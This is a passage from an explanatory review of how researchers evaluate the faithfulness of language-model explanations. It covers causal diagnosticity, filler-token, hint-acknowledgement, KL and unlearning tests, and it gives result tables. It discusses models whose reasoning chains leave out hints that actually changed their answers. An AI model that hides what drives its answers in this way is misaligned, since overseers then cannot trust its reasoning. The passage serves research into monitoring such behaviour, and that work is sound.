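None of these comparisons shows which metric is right, and Sun and colleagues accept that no gold standard exists. One alternative is to construct pairs of explanations where researchers already know which is more faithful, and see whether a metric prefers it. The probability that it does is the metric's diagnosticity:

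D(F) = P( F ranks *u* above *v* | *u* is more faithful than *v* )

Earlier work had applied this to heat maps, using random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Random text wouldn't work as an explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found another way to make unfaithful ones. They gave two copies of a model different facts that lead to the same answer. In one copy Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" should be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. They call this causal diagnosticity and used four tasks to measure it:

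| Task | Question | Reason in one copy | Reason in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | No, she is a researcher | No, she is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | France, because Paris is its capital | France, because Paris is a city there |
| Counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Two, apple and grape | Two, dog and grape |
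| Multi-step reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | No, 4 is fewer than 7 | No, 3 is fewer than 7 |

For each pair, a metric gets 1 point if it scores the faithful explanation higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Diagnosticity is the average. A metric that is right on six pairs out of ten, ties on two and is wrong on two gets (6 + 1) / 10 = 0.70, while one that assigns random scores gets about 0.50. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order, on three of the tasks:

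| Metric | Fact checking | Counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

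The filler tokens metric did best overall and was the only one that reliably beat chance on multi-step reasoning. The table uses graded scores for every metric except simulatability, and graded scores mostly did better than yes-or-no scores. For Qwen on fact checking, switching to a yes-or-no score lowered the filler tokens result from 0.83 to 0.50.

The success of filler tokens probably has little to do with whether the model needs its explanation. The graded score is the probability of the answer after reading the explanation, minus its probability after reading dots:

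score = P(answer | explanation) − P(answer | dots)

Both explanations in a pair belong to the same question, so if the same dots replace each of them, the second term is identical and cancels out. The explanation that makes the model more confident then scores higher. The main experiment used three dots for every character, so the two strings of dots could differ in length. When Zaman and Srivastava instead used the same dots for every explanation, diagnosticity improved on three tasks and stayed about the same on the fourth. The cancellation also explains the 0.50 for yes-or-no scores, because both explanations in a pair will nearly always get the same verdict.

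The high score therefore mainly shows that the model is more confident after reading an explanation that agrees with the fact it was given. In the main experiments, that fact was a sentence in the prompt, so a model could lose confidence because an explanation contradicts the prompt, whether or not the model used the fact to answer.

### Whether the model uses the edited fact

The method assumes that each copy of the model answers for the reason the researchers gave it. In the fact-checking task, the answer provides some evidence of this, because a model that ignored the edit should say that Rihanna is a singer. The answers in the other tasks don't provide this evidence. A model that ignores the claim that a dog is a fruit will still count two fruits (the apple and the grape). The explanation labelled faithful to that copy would then be false, and a good metric would lose points for rejecting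 it.

Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring how often the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did so in the fact-checking task, but less than half the time in the analogy task, where the edits contradict well-known facts about capital cities. They therefore call the analogy results unreliable. CC-SHAP scored 0.32 for Qwen and 0.94 for Gemma on that task, which might reflect wrong labels as much as the quality of the metric.

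Even a good result on this check isn't conclusive, because a sentence in the prompt makes similar sentences more probable whether or not the model uses it to answer. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, they often didn't reflect the edits in the analogy and counting tasks. Editing the weights instead of the prompt worked better on those two tasks but much worse on fact checking.

Causal diagnosticity also can't evaluate every metric. It requires a metric that can score an explanation supplied by someone else, but in the inserted-word test the model has to write a new explanation after each change. The hint test also requires new explanations, so causal diagnosticity can't be used to decide between the hint test and the other metrics.

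### Acknowledgement as a yardstick

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* checks its metrics against the hint test instead. Four language models judged how often Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B acknowledged hints that had changed their answers to difficult science questions. Qwen acknowledged such hints much more often. The researchers then checked whether their own metrics also rated Qwen as more faithful.

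The measure of sufficiency and the two gradient measures gave the same order. The KL measure of necessity gave the opposite order, because blocking access to the chain changed Qwen's answers less. The researchers conclude that the KL measure is biased.

But the KL measure may have been right. Acknowledgement is evidence that a chain is complete, and a chain can be complete without being necessary for the answer. A chain such as "I'll go with the professor's answer" should score high on acknowledgement and low on necessity, because the model can still get the professor's opinion from the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava's results give another reason to doubt acknowledgement as a standard for judging the measure, since many chains that never acknowledge a hint still affect the answer.

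The check also involved only two models, so any measure had an even chance of putting them in the expected order by luck. The differences were statistically significant, which shows that the models differ on each measure but not that faithfulness is the cause. Agreement across a dozen models would be much better evidence, provided the order didn't depend on the judge, as it did in Young's study.

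The researchers have another reason to distrust KL measures. In a model trained to repair code, the KL measure of how much the prompt bypasses the chain depended strongly on how uncertain the model's answers were, while the corresponding gradient measure varied much more smoothly. This objection is more convincing than the reversed ranking because it doesn't rely on acknowledgement.

### Separating the causes of disagreement

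Metrics can disagree because they measure different notions of faithfulness. The hint test and the unlearning test would give different results on the nitrogen argument even if both worked perfectly, because the argument omits the professor but includes a fact the model used. Averaging the scores would hide this disagreement. A model that scores 90% on the hint test and 30% on the unlearning test would have the same average as a model with those scores reversed, but a developer worried about hidden influences should prefer the first.

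Metrics can also apply the same notion of faithfulness in different ways. The filler-token and added-mistake tests both measure causal faithfulness, but they change the reasoning text differently. Keyword matching and Sonnet both classified chains by whether they acknowledged a hint, but used different standards. Researchers can manage these disagreements by stating in advance which changes and standards they will use, and by reporting the result for each instead of choosing one.

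The remaining disagreements come from measurement error. If Sonnet had only applied a stricter standard than Young's combined method, the combined method would have accepted every chain that Sonnet did. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, it accepted all but two of them. But for hints in metadata, Sonnet accepted 297 chains that the combined method rejected. One of these chains says that an answer fits "the expected format", which Sonnet counted as a reference to the metadata. In such cases, either the combined method missed a real acknowledgement or Sonnet counted one that wasn't there.

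Chance also affects the scores. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on the same 100 examples, most results varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP was much more stable, though stability doesn't show that a metric measures the right thing.

An experimental setting can matter as much as the model. Before running the unlearning test on Gemma 3 4B, Zaman and Srivastava tried different learning rates, which control how strongly the training changes the weights. These are some of the results on school science questions:

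| Learning rate | Answers to other questions left unchanged | Chains that counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 100% | 3% |
| 0.000005 | 97% | 27% |
| 0.00001 | 89% | 80% |
| 0.00005 | 52% | 100% |

At the highest learning rate shown, every chain passes the test, but the training also changes about half of the model's answers to other questions. At the lowest rate, the model forgets hardly anything. Doubling the rate from 0.000005 to 0.00001 triples the share of faithful chains, so a single percentage from this test means little without the learning rate and the share of other answers that changed.

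To separate classifier error from differences of definition in Young's data, people could label a few hundred of the disputed chains twice, once for whether the chain mentions the hint and once for whether it presents the hint as a reason. A classifier would be in error where it disagreed with the labels for the question it was meant to answer. Any remaining gap between the classifiers would come from their definitions.
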